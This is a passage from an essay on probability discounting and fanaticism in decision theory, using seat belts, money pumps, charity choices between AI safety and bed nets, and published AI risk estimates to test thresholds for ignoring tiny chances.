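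*Some thoughts on fanaticism* disputes the comparison partly because wearing a belt takes almost no sacrifice, while a fanatic would sacrifice any amount. The author supposes that $100 million could buy either a one-in-a-million chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which would save 10¹⁴ future lives, or the certain rescue of 100,000 people now. For seat belts to be a fair comparison, fastening one would have to be about a billionth as bad as death, and the author doubts that it is. But if fastening a belt takes two seconds and death takes away 40 years of life, the ratio is about 1.6 billionths, which is close. The author's objection is stronger when it concerns the absolute size of the sacrifice, since few people who would give up two seconds for a one-in-a-million chance would also give up 100,000 lives for a chance that small.

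The author also objects that nobody decides about belts 500 miles at a time. The same journey could be split into 500 one-mile drives, and someone who judged each mile separately could ignore the risk every time. The author therefore treats wearing a belt as a policy against the lifetime risk of dying in a crash, given in the post as about 1 in 100. That figure does not fit the risk per mile, because reaching it would take five million miles of driving. At the per-mile rate, someone who drives 600,000 miles in her life has a risk of about 1 in 830, which is still well above 1 in 10,000.

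Grouping decisions by lifetime doesn't settle which decisions belong in the group. Suppose someone will drive 30,000 miles and cycle 2,100 miles in her life. At Greaves and MacAskill's rates, each activity carries a risk of death of about 1 in 17,000. Assume that belts and helmets would prevent all of these deaths. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, she should wear neither if she judges driving and cycling separately, but both if she judges them together. A commenter who raised this problem added that if she may separate cars from bicycles, she could also separate main roads from side roads. The post's author would group driving and cycling because it matters little to a person which one kills her, and suggests that all decisions that might kill her may belong in one group.

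This answer groups choices by what is at stake, which is less arbitrary than grouping them by vehicle. But each choice added to the group lowers the threshold for a single choice. A driver who judges 40,000 equally risky trips together counts any risk above about 1 in 400 million per trip. If her group contains a million such decisions, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10 billion. The commenter objected that her threshold in practice would then be far lower than the one she had chosen, and that a large enough group would bring her back to maximising expected utility. Expected utility is expected value with outcomes measured by how much she cares about them. The objection is strongest if the group includes other people's decisions. One person makes a limited number of decisions, and 1 in 10 billion is still 100,000 times higher than Pascal's one-in-a-quadrillion estimate for the mugger.

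A sharp threshold also gives too much importance to the exact size of the group. The belt is worth nothing to someone who will make 999 trips and a lot to someone who will make 1,001. Kosonen shows that discounters will pay a fixed sum to raise a probability from just below the threshold to just above it, however small the increase. Monton discusses one remedy, which is to reduce the weight of probabilities gradually as they approach the threshold. This lowers the sum discounters will pay, although a larger prize can raise it again. Kosonen considers the problem less serious than others because the buyer at least gets something for her money.

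### Bets that look better in a series

The economist Paul Samuelson once asked a colleague whether he would take a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of losing money.

Thoma uses this story against the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, risk-weighted expected utility. The theory lets people give the chance of doing better than the worst outcome less weight than its probability, for example by squaring the probability. Samuelson's bet has a worst outcome of −$100 and a 50% chance of $300 more. Since 0.5² is 0.25, someone who squares probabilities values the bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 and refuses it. By the same rule, she values a hundred bets at about $4,005 and accepts any series of three or more.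 As the series gets longer, the value per bet approaches $50, the ordinary expected value of one bet.

People face risky choices all their lives, such as how to invest their savings or whether to trust an unreliable train. Thoma argues that a resolute agent should treat each choice as she would if she were planning all her life's decisions at once. If she does, she will handle small bets almost exactly as an expected utility maximiser would, and her risk aversion will hardly ever show. If she may instead consider her choices singly or in whatever groups she likes, nearly anything she does can be justified under the theory, so it gives her little guidance. Zhao argues similarly in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a consistent policy of maximising expected value once they consider all their moral decisions together.

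The complaint about guidance applies fully to thresholds. A driver who can choose how to group her trips can justify either wearing the seat belt or leaving it off, using the same threshold and the same evidence.

The argument that the theories converge applies only in part. A long series of Samuelson's bets is attractive because gains and losses average out, whereas a long series of car trips matters because it raises the total risk above the threshold. A lifetime is not long enough to raise every risk that far. If a mugger made Pascal a fresh one-in-a-quadrillion offer on each of 40,000 trips, the chance that any offer was genuine would still be only about 1 in 25 billion. Pascal could ignore them all, while someone who maximised expected value with no upper limit would pay every time if the promised reward were large enough. A discounter who plans her whole life at once would therefore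 follow expected value on seat belts but not on muggers, which is roughly what defenders of discounting want. Thoma's own result is also about small stakes.

### Paying for a ticket twice

A money pump is a series of trades that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. Kosonen argues that the Independence Money Pump is a serious problem for probability discounting. In this version, which uses invented figures, the discounter's threshold is 1 in 10,000 and she values money in proportion to its amount.

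1. She holds a ticket with a 1 in 8,000 chance of $1 million. The chance is above her threshold, so the ticket is worth $125 to her.
2. Before the draw, a dealer offers her an identical ticket in exchange for hers plus $10. If she refuses and her ticket wins, he will let her swap the million for a coin toss that pays $10 million on heads and nothing on tails.
3. She considers what she would do if she won. The toss would be worth $5 million to her, so she would swap.
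4. Refusing the dealer's first offer therefore amounts to holding a 1 in 16,000 chance of $10 million. That is below her threshold, so it is worth nothing to her.
5. Paying the $10 leaves her $115 better off than that by her own reckoning, so she pays.

Whatever happens in the draw, she has $10 less than if she had turned down both offers and kept her ticket. She loses the money because her preferences violate Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one thing to another must also prefer a chance of the first to an equal chance of the second, all else being equal. She prefers the coin toss to the million, but prefers a 1 in 8,000 chance of the million to the same chance of the toss.

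Kosonen notes that judging similar choices together, as Monton and Nicholas Smith recommend, does not prevent this loss. The dealer makes his offers only once, so there is no series of similar tickets to add up. She would keep her $10 here if she considered only the next choice, but that approach fails when the dealer reverses the order. If she starts with the 1 in 16,000 chance of $10 million, she pays $10 to swap it for the ticket with a 1 in 8,000 chance of $1 million. If that ticket wins, she swaps the million for the coin toss for $10 million. She has then paid $10 for the same chance she started with.

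A resolute agent has a better answer, which is to decide at the outset to refuse both offers and stick to that decision even if her ticket wins. She gives up a favourable coin toss, but many people would rather keep the million. The driver needed the same ability to stick to a plan in order to wear her belt on the last trip.

However, resoluteness has a terrible result when the later gamble includes a disaster. The tail discounter who would pay to commit herself to a coin toss that wins her $1 or loses her $1,000,000 doesn't need to pay if she is resolute. She plans to toss because the loss has only a 1% chance at the outset, and she still tosses when that chance has risen to 50% and she could walk away. Kosonen, whose own example has a 49% chance of a very bad outcome, says no reasonable theory recommends this.

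In a blog post, Pruss (2023) finds it very odd that a tiny probability of a terrible deal could be a good deal. He adds that the problem remains even if we discount small probabilities gradually, as long as those below some point count for nothing.

A discounter could try to be resolute only when it does her no harm, for example by refusing to pay for any plan she could keep for free. Kosonen replies with a dealer who sells the same ticket for $10 with a later offer of a coin toss, or for $20 without it. A buyer who starts with a chance she regards as worthless foresees that she would accept the toss, so she pays $20 to avoid the offer. Her rule does not stop her, because she never owned the ticket. Expected utility maximizers who set no upper limit on value are also open to money pumps, but those depend on infinite cases, while the discounter loses money after two simple offers.

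### Fanatical verdicts or circular preferences

A discounter who groups improbable outcomes needs an exact rule for which ones to ignore. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that every such rule leads either to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected value or to circular preferences.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives an example of how fanaticism can return despite a probability threshold. Suppose a person ignores any prize with a probability below one in a million. She can exchange one unit of value for a gamble with a 1 in 1.5 million chance of paying ten million units, the same chance of paying one unit, and otherwise no payout. She would ignore each prize separately, but pooling them gives her a 1 in 750,000 chance of about five million units on average. That is worth more than six units, so she accepts the gamble because of a prize she meant to ignore.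 The post proposes pooling only prizes of similar size, but concedes that this fails for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each 100 times larger than the one before.

Ignoring small differences in risk can make the driver's preferences circular. Suppose she compares policies two at a time and ignores any difference in risk below 1 in 10,000. Leaving the belt off for 800 trips saves her about 27 minutes and adds a risk of 1 in 12,500, which she ignores. She therefore prefers wearing it on 39,200 trips to wearing it on all 40,000. For the same reason she prefers 38,400 to 39,200, and after 50 such steps she reaches a policy of never wearing it. Yet she prefers always wearing the belt to never wearing it, because never wearing it adds a risk of 1 in 250.

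The post proposes that she keep a running total of the risk she has accepted and count that risk once the total passes the threshold. If she starts from always wearing the belt, she stops after the first step, because a second would take the total to 1 in 6,250. But if she starts from never wearing it and considers wearing it on 800 more trips at a time, she sees no benefit in the first step and refuses it, so no total builds up. Two drivers with the same threshold could therefore settle on opposite policies because they started from different ones.

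Cibinel also argues that a threshold that varies with context does not escape the dilemma. The driver could break her circle by lowering her threshold to 1 in 100 million when deciding about seat belts, so that every trip counts. But if someone offered her a 1 in 50 million chance of an enormous reward in that context, she would have to count that too, and a large enough reward could outweigh almost anything.

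Tail discounting gives each option a value that does not depend on the alternatives, so it cannot produce a circle. It has the other problem instead, as when Pascal pays the mugger because he already has a decent chance of heaven. Cibinel concludes that without a general framework for discounting, people must either accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or question whether a theory of rational decision is viable. The driver's circle is harder for a defender of discounting to dismiss than a few strange verdicts about lotteries that nobody will ever face, because a real driver could follow each policy in it.

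### A funder that gives every year

A foundation that makes 100 alignment grants a year for 20 years is in much the same position as the driver. If each grant has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and these chances add up, the programme has a 1 in 50,000 chance. With a threshold of one in a million, the foundation would reject each grant on its own but accept the programme. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it would reject both, and the programme would have to run for a century at the same rate to meet the threshold.

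The grants are easy to group because they all aim to prevent the same kind of catastrophe. If the foundation also pays for work on pandemics, it has to decide whether to include that work in the same total, just as the driver had to decide about her bicycle.

A foundation can bind itself more firmly than a driver can, for instance by signing a ten-year agreement or setting money aside. But its trustees will change, and later ones may decide each year's grants afresh. To the extent that they do, the programme is the work of several agents, and treating their choices as a group needs a separate defence. A foundation that plans to close will also face a version of the last trip. Its final 50 grants have a combined chance of only 1 in 2 million, so trustees who consider only the remaining grants would stop early.

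The foundation also learns from its results. A failed project may show that similar ones are not worth funding, whereas a driver who arrives safely learns almost nothing about whether to wear the belt tomorrow. A resolute funder can use what she learns, because her plan binds her only while nothing unexpected happens.

Once the programme has passed the threshold, the foundation has to decide which grants belong in it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends ignoring an imaginary alignment researcher whose work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10²⁰. But if the foundation turned that researcher away because the work falls below the threshold, it would have to turn everyone else away for the same reason. It could compare applicants by expected value instead, and the researcher would then lose to the others, who each do about a trillion times more. Once it had funded all the others, however,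 expected value would give it no reason to stop, because at the post's figure of 10²⁴ future people, the researcher's work would save 10,000 lives in expectation.

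## A $10,000 donation to AI safety

A foundation that makes hundreds of grants can add up their chances of preventing a catastrophe, but someone who gives $10,000 once has only a single chance. Kosonen calculates how small that chance is for an imaginary donor, Shivani, who can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, or to a cause that aims to prevent human extinction. The foundation saves a life for a little over $4,000, so her donation would save about 2.5 lives there.

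For AI safety, Kosonen takes two estimates from Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the next hundred years at 0.1%. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The rest is arithmetic:

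1. Removing 1% of a 0.1% risk lowers it by 1 in 100,000.
2. Shivani's $10,000 is 1/100,000 of $1 billion.
3. If the risk falls in proportion to spending, she lowers it by 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, which is 1 in 10 billion.

Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose a low figure, 0.1%. Expert estimates tend to lie between 1% and 10%, and the median in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. Greaves and MacAskill have no comparable support for the 1%, which they offer as their own judgement. They say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

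Shivani's other options are even less likely to prevent extinction. Kosonen calculates that $10,000 would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 50 trillion if spent on pandemic prevention, and by 1 in 33 quadrillion if spent on detecting asteroids. The asteroid figure is below even Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion.

If Shivani maximises expected value, she gives to AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate of the future population is 10¹⁴ people, and a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving that many is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. AI safety would match the 2.5 lives saved by bed nets even if there were only 25 billion future people, which Kosonen calculates would be the case if humanity could expect to last another 265 years. Bed nets are therefore the better choice only if Shivani has some reason to ignore her chance of preventing a catastrophe.

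### The No Difference Argument

Kosonen considers one such reason, which she calls the No Difference Argument. According to this argument, Shivani is so unlikely to affect whether an existential catastrophe happens that she should ignore the possibility. State discounting supports it most naturally. In the version Kosonen examines most closely, Shivani compares each charity separately with doing nothing. For AI safety, she divides the world into three states:

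| | Catastrophe whatever she does | Her donation decides | No catastrophe whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | About 99.9% |
| She gives to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| She does nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If Shivani's threshold is higher than 1 in 10 billion, she ignores the middle state, and AI safety then beats doing nothing only on a tie-break. Kosonen assumes that the malaria donation saves two lives for certain, rounding down from 2.5. That donation is better than doing nothing even without a tie-break, so she buys bed nets.

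Assuming certainty makes little difference here. If the 2.5 lives are the sum of many small, independent chances, a $10,000 donation has about a 92% chance of saving at least one person. The assumption would matter more for a very small gift. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this in a discussion under Thornley's *Paper summary* (2022), a forum post on Greaves and MacAskill's argument. He pointed out that $25 is very unlikely to cause the malaria charity to carry out an extra distribution. A donor who ignores small chances of making a difference might therefore have to reject small gifts to either charity.

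### Choosing the states

Kosonen's first objection is that the choice of three states is arbitrary. Shivani doesn't have to group all AI catastrophes together, and if she divides the states finely enough, the probability of each one falls below her threshold, just as it does for a naive discounter who divides outcomes finely enough.

The same reasoning applies to the bed nets. Suppose they protect 2,000 children for 1,000 days. A donation that saves 2.5 lives on average then has about a 1 in 800,000 chance of saving a particular child on a particular day. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, Shivani could ignore each of these possibilities and conclude that the nets do no good. She avoids this by grouping all the ways of saving a child, but she then needs a reason for grouping them that doesn't depend on the answer she wants.

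Kosonen thinks the only non-arbitrary ways to divide states are as finely as possible or by how good their outcomes are. Under the second, two situations belong to the same state if each option has equally good results in both. But this no longer captures the idea that Shivani should ignore a catastrophe only when she is unlikely to affect it. A donor rich enough to have a 10% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe might have that chance spread evenly over 2,000 scenarios that differ slightly in value. Each would have a probability of 1 in 20,000, so with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 she would ignore them all.

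The three-state table also omits the possibility that a catastrophe happens only because Shivani donates, which may be far more likely than it sounds. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even trivial choices almost certainly have large effects that nobody can foresee, partly because they change who will be born. If her donation changed history so thoroughly that a catastrophe with it and a catastrophe without it were independent events, the chance of a catastrophe that happens only if she does not donate would be almost 1 in 1,000. The chance of one that happens only if she does would be lower by 1 in 10 billion. Both chances are well above Buffon's threshold, so a state discounter would count both, and the difference between them would give AI safety its full expected value.

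Complete independence is an extreme assumption, but even a fifth of that effect would bring both chances above Buffon's threshold. A defender of the No Difference Argument could reply that only the intended effects of the research should count. This reply would restore the original verdict, but it would require another restriction on how to divide up the states.

### Two space programmes

Dividing states by the value of their outcomes can also lead someone to choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Kosonen imagines that humanity has a billion years left on Earth and can choose between two programmes for settling space, which cost the same small amount. Their results depend on which of four events happens:

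| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is clearly the better choice, since it gives humanity three billion more years if B happens and the same number if it doesn't. Now suppose the chooser has a threshold just above 2%, compares each programme with doing nothing, and values each year equally.

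Under Programme 1, events B and C have the same result, so they form one state with a probability of 2%. She ignores this state and scales up the remaining probabilities. Leaving out the cost, the programme is worth (3% × 2 + 95% × 1) ÷ 98%, or about 1.03 billion years. Under Programme 2, B has the same result as A, so they form one state with a probability of 4%. She ignores only C, and the programme is worth (4% × 2 + 95% × 1) ÷ 99%, or about 1.04 billion years. She therefore chooses Programme 2. However, she ignores event B only when she evaluates Programme 1, which does better than Programme 2 in that event.

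The tie-break that helped in simpler cases does not help here, because the two values differ. Kosonen grants that someone might find another way of dividing the states that avoids the problem. One obvious way is to compare the options with each other instead of with doing nothing. The programmes would then differ only if B happens. The chooser would ignore that event, find a tie and break it by full expected value, which favours Programme 1.

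### A circle of three charities

Direct comparison has a different defect, which Kosonen illustrates with three charities. In her example, Shivani believes there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and ignores probabilities below 2%. These figures are far higher than is realistic, but they keep the example simple.

| Option | Risk of AI catastrophe | Lives saved now |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 5% | 2 |
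| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |
| Mixed AI safety | 4% | 1 |

Shivani prefers pure AI safety to the malaria charity, because a 2% chance of averting a catastrophe is large enough for her to count and matters far more than two lives. She prefers the malaria charity to mixed AI safety, because she ignores a 1% difference in risk and the malaria charity saves one more life. For the same reason, she prefers mixed AI safety to pure AI safety. Her preferences form a cycle, so whichever charity she chooses, she prefers another.

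She could instead divide the states by comparing all three options at once. Her choice then affects the catastrophe in two states. In one, either kind of AI safety work would prevent it, and in the other only the pure kind would. Each state has a probability of 1%, so she ignores both and gives to the malaria charity. This avoids a circle within a single choice, but if the mixed charity then closes, Shivani should switch to pure AI safety, even though she was never going to support the mixed charity. Kosonen also notes that adding more charities that reduce extinction risk can divide the chance of making a difference into smaller pieces, which would make giving to any of them harder to justify.

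Kosonen's objections are to state discounting as a general theory of rational choice, and they don't bear directly on Shivani's original choice. When the only options are the malaria charity and one AI safety charity, and the chance of making a difference is 1 in 10 billion, state discounting gives a clear answer and no circle arises. The objections still weaken the No Difference Argument, because Shivani needs some theory to justify ignoring her chance of preventing a catastrophe, and state discounting has bad implications in other cases.

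### How much money reaches each threshold

At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, each dollar lowers the risk by 1 in 100 trillion. Dividing a threshold by this rate gives the budget at which a donor's chance of making a difference becomes large enough to count. The table also gives the budget if the risk of catastrophe is 10% instead of 0.1% and $1 billion still removes 1% of it:

| Threshold | Source | Budget with a 0.1% risk | Budget with a 10% risk |
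|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | 5 cents | 0.05 cents |
| 1 in 1 million | US cut-off for one person's cancer risk | $100 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | $690 million | $6.9 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | Daniel Bernoulli | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | $10 billion | $100 million |

Almost any donation is large enough to meet Monton's threshold. Shivani's $10,000 is too small for the others by a factor of at least 100, even if the risk is 10%. At that risk, a large foundation could reach several of them, but if the risk is 0.1%, reaching Buffon's would take the budget of a government programme. The figures for a 0.1% risk also can't be extended much further, because $10 billion would remove a tenth of the risk and $100 billion would remove all of it. At that level of risk, no budget could give anyone more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of making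 a difference.

A foundation with exactly enough money to reach a threshold can have the same circular preferences as Shivani when it decides how to divide its budget. Suppose it has $100 million, uses Buffon's threshold and thinks the risk is 10%. Spending everything on AI safety would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, while spending everything on bed nets would save 25,000 people. An even split would lower the risk by 1 in 20,000 and save 12,500 people. The foundation prefers AI safety to nets because it counts the 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone alive. But it prefers nets to the even split, and the even split to AI safety, because in both comparisons it ignores the 1 in 20,000 difference in risk and considers only the lives saved by nets. Kosonen's example used an unrealistic 2% threshold, but this one needs only a realistic threshold and an ordinary decision about how to split a budget.

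### Newer estimates of the risk

Recent estimates of the danger are much higher than 0.1%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The paper's own respondents had a median of about 50%, but they had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard, so that figure reflects who goes to such events more than it reflects the risk.

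*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the researchers' question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same human writing and probably did not reach their answers independently.

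Named experts disagree far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10–20% for the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that they cover different periods and outcomes. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such numbers and that they make a guess sound scientific.

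Shivani does not have to settle this disagreement to see how much it could matter to her. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, whatever its size, the estimates have these consequences:

| Estimate of the risk | Chance that $10,000 makes a difference | Budget that reaches Buffon's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, Greaves and MacAskill's low figure | 1 in 10 billion | $10 billion |
| 5%, median of AI researchers | 1 in 200 million | $200 million |
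| 10%, median of language models | 1 in 100 million | $100 million |
| 16.2%, mean of AI researchers | 1 in 62 million | $62 million |
| 99.9%, Yampolskiy | 1 in 10 million | $10 million |

Even someone nearly certain of catastrophe would give Shivani only a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing it. A higher risk estimate helps large funders reach the historical thresholds, but it can't bring a $10,000 donation up to them. If the risk is 10%, she would have a one-in-a-million chance only if $1 billion of spending eliminated the risk entirely.

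The higher risk estimates do change what she gives up by ignoring her chance. If the risk is 0.1%, her donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving the 8 billion people now alive, which is worth 0.8 lives. Bed nets would save 2.5, so AI safety beats them only if she counts future people. If the risk is 10%, her chance rises to 1 in 100 million, which is worth 80 lives. She would then be giving up 80 expected lives to save 2.5, and could no longer say that she was only declining to gamble on a distant future.

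### What the money buys

Estimates of how far money reduces the risk are scarcer and older. The careers charity 80,000 Hours once estimated that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk from AI by 1%. A forum post, *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, assumes that the spending lasts 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and takes the 1% as a share of Ord's 10% risk. On those assumptions, $10,000 has a 1 in 300 million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The post says it is unclear whether 80,000 Hours meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point, which would make the chance 1 in 30 million.

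Shah is more optimistic than Greaves and MacAskill. In the discussion under Thornley's post, he said he knew of nobody working to prevent catastrophe who believes that $1 billion lowers its probability by only 1 in 100,000. He also thought his own actions were more likely to avert an existential catastrophe than his vote was to decide the next US presidential election. He gave no figure for either probability. People who have chosen to work on a problem may overestimate how much they can do about it, but they also know the work better than most outsiders, and Greaves and MacAskill meant their figure as a lower bound.

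Another participant, Jack Malde, replied that the risk may be high even though any one person can reduce it only very slightly. He also thought it fair to judge a choice over the time people usually commit to it, which here may be a whole career. Suppose a researcher costs $150,000 a year to employ and works for 40 years, for a total of $6 million. With a 10% risk and Greaves and MacAskill's 1%, her career has about a 1 in 170,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is 600 times Shivani's chance and only slightly below Condorcet's threshold. Kosonen likewise allows that people who work on the problem themselves may have a chance worth counting, even if small donors do not.

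The 1% estimate also depends on when it was made. Greaves and MacAskill describe a field in which the only major foundation concentrating on these issues, Open Philanthropy, spent under $30 million a year on them in 2020. At that rate, spending $1 billion would have taken more than 33 years. They call this neglect crucial to their argument, and say they are unsure whether their conclusion would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on such causes. Spending has almost certainly grown since 2020, so another $1 billion may achieve less than it would have then, unless better research methods or more capable AI tools have made spending more effective.

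### Why the effect may not be proportional

In an earlier draft, quoted in the critical blog post *against longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill explicitly assumed proportional effects. In the 2021 version, they call the proportional estimate approximately correct and consider how it could fail.

If returns diminish, early donations achieve more than later ones of the same size. Greaves and MacAskill think this is more likely, because sensible donors pay for the best projects first and researchers have observed diminishing returns in many other fields. If returns increase, a small donation achieves less than its proportional share. For instance, a laboratory may need a $5 million computing cluster before it can run any experiments, so the first $10,000 buys nothing useful.

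The size of the error depends on how much other people have already given. The table below compares the proportional curve with two invented ones. All three reach a 1 in 100,000 reduction at $1 billion and differ only in how the reduction builds up.

| How the reduction grows | Effect of the first $10,000 | Effect of the last $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root of spending | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 20 billion |
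| In proportion to spending | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| With the square of spending | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 5 billion |

Diminishing returns therefore increase the effect of Shivani's donation only if she gives early. If others have already provided most of the $1 billion, diminishing returns halve its effect. Increasing returns reduce the effect of the first gift to almost nothing but double that of the last.

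The proportional estimate may still hold when a project needs a fixed sum. If the cluster costs $5 million and Shivani has no idea how much other donors will give, she might think there is a 1 in 500 chance that her $10,000 completes the sum. That chance of causing the whole purchase is worth as much in expectation as a proportional share of it. If she knows that the appeal will remain $3 million short, her money achieves nothing. She can avoid this by asking the laboratory what it would do with another $10,000. She would probably learn more from the answer than from another estimate of the risk from AI.

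Some of the money may also do harm. One reply to *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* suggests that early donors to AI safety research may have no easy successes to fund, because the field has not yet settled on its basic methods. According to the reply, it is also unclear whether past efforts, apart from recruiting people to the field, have done more good than harm. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that success is no more likely than making things worse. If they are right, the expected effect is positive, but it could still be much smaller than the chance of helping. For example, a donation with a 3 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2 in 10 billion chance of causing one lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion overall. A state discounter has to compare each of these two chances with her threshold separately, so her verdict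 depends on more than the net figure that Kosonen uses.

### Whose probability counts

All these figures are opinions, and a threshold needs a rule about whose opinion to use. The question came up in a forum discussion of Open Philanthropy's "hits-based giving", the practice of funding projects that will probably fail but would do a great deal of good if they succeeded. One participant thought the foundation was willing to fund things that would turn out to have had no chance. Wilkinson, who comments there as HaydenW, replied that they had different notions of probability in mind, one being the grant-maker's confidence and the other the objective chance of success.

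In a longer comment, Wilkinson doubts that objective chances can guide decisions. He says that many of them may be 0 or 1, perhaps including the chance of an AI catastrophe. Shivani's donation would then either certainly prevent a catastrophe or certainly not prevent one. A threshold for ignoring small chances would be useless to her, because the chance would be 0 or 1 and she could not find out which. Similarly, a coin that has already landed under a cup is definitely heads or tails, but someone betting on it should still treat the odds as even.

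A grant-maker can find her own degree of confidence by asking herself, but Wilkinson points out that it may not fit with her other beliefs. Relying on it also makes the threshold easy to pass. Suppose two foundations each have $10 million, use Buffon's threshold and think the risk is 10%. One believes that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, so it puts its chance of making a difference at 1 in 100,000 and ignores that chance. The other believes that $1 billion would remove 10% of the risk, so it puts its chance at 1 in 10,000 and funds the work. Nobody has the evidence to say which is right, so whether a foundation funds the work depends on how confident it is.

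An expected value maximiser must rely on the same doubtful estimates, but her decision is less sensitive to them when the stakes are very large. With 10¹⁴ future people, Shivani's chance could be up to 4,000 times smaller than Kosonen's figure and AI safety would still be at least as good as bed nets. But if a discounter's chance is close to her threshold, a slight change in an estimate can reverse her decision.

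Wilkinson favours the probability that a person's evidence supports, whether or not she believes it. By this standard, the more confident foundation may count its 1 in 10,000 chance only if its evidence justifies that confidence. But nobody can calculate such probabilities exactly, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that objective guidance on the key numbers is very limited. They do think some numbers are unreasonable, such as a 0.001% risk combined with a reduction of 0.001% of that risk for $1 billion. Those numbers would give $10,000 a 1 in 1 quadrillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is still twice Monton's threshold. At the other extreme, Yampolskiy's near-certainty of catastrophe gives a chance of 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the one-in-a-million cut-off. Everything between those extremes is above Monton's threshold and below the historical ones, so Shivani needs to know the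 exact probability only if her own threshold is somewhere in between, such as one in a billion.

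## Many defences against one asteroid

If Shivani ignores her 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, other donors can ignore theirs for the same reason. A hundred thousand of them, with $10,000 each, would withhold $1 billion. Kosonen thinks this is a serious problem for probability discounting and illustrates it with a simpler case. An asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless something stops it. Many operators each control one defence system, which has a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid and costs a little to launch.

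She gives no figures, but her description would fit 100,000 defences that each cost $10,000 to launch and have an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If every operator launches, the chance that all the defences miss is (19,999/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Launching them all therefore costs $1 billion and has about a 99.3% chance of saving 8 billion people.

A single launch decides the outcome only if it hits and every other defence misses. The more operators launch, the less likely this is:

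| Other defences launched | Chance that they all miss | Chance that one more decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 37% | 1 in 54,000 |
| 50,000 | 8% | 1 in 244,000 |
| 99,999 | 0.7% | 1 in 3 million |

A state discounter with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 ignores every chance in the last column. She counts the $10,000 cost and no benefit, so she does nothing, whatever she expects the others to do. If all the operators reason this way, the asteroid hits. An operator who maximised expected value would launch even if everyone else did, because a 1 in 3 million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth about 2,700 lives.

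### Each operator and the group

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) introduced the term Each-We Dilemma for a case in which each person does better by a theory's standard but the group does worse by the same standard. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two people who each pursue their own interests both end up worse off than if neither had. The operators' case is stranger because none of them is selfish. They all want someone to stop the asteroid, and they would all consider $1 billion a bargain.

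Parfit thought that consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results, could not produce these dilemmas, because they give everyone the same aim. The operators share an aim, but each asks whether her own launch is likely enough to achieve it. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows how this concern can lead well-meaning people to a worse outcome. In its example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does some slight harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both choose the risky project, they will certainly save four people and do no harm. But if both dislike risk in the difference they personally make, they choose the safe project, save the same number of people and do the harm twice.

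Greaves and colleagues add that ignoring tiny probabilities leads to very similar problems. They define strong collective defeat, roughly, as a situation in which people agree about the probabilities, yet every stable combination of choices is sometimes worse than another combination and never better than it. A combination is stable if nobody would change her own choice given what the others do.

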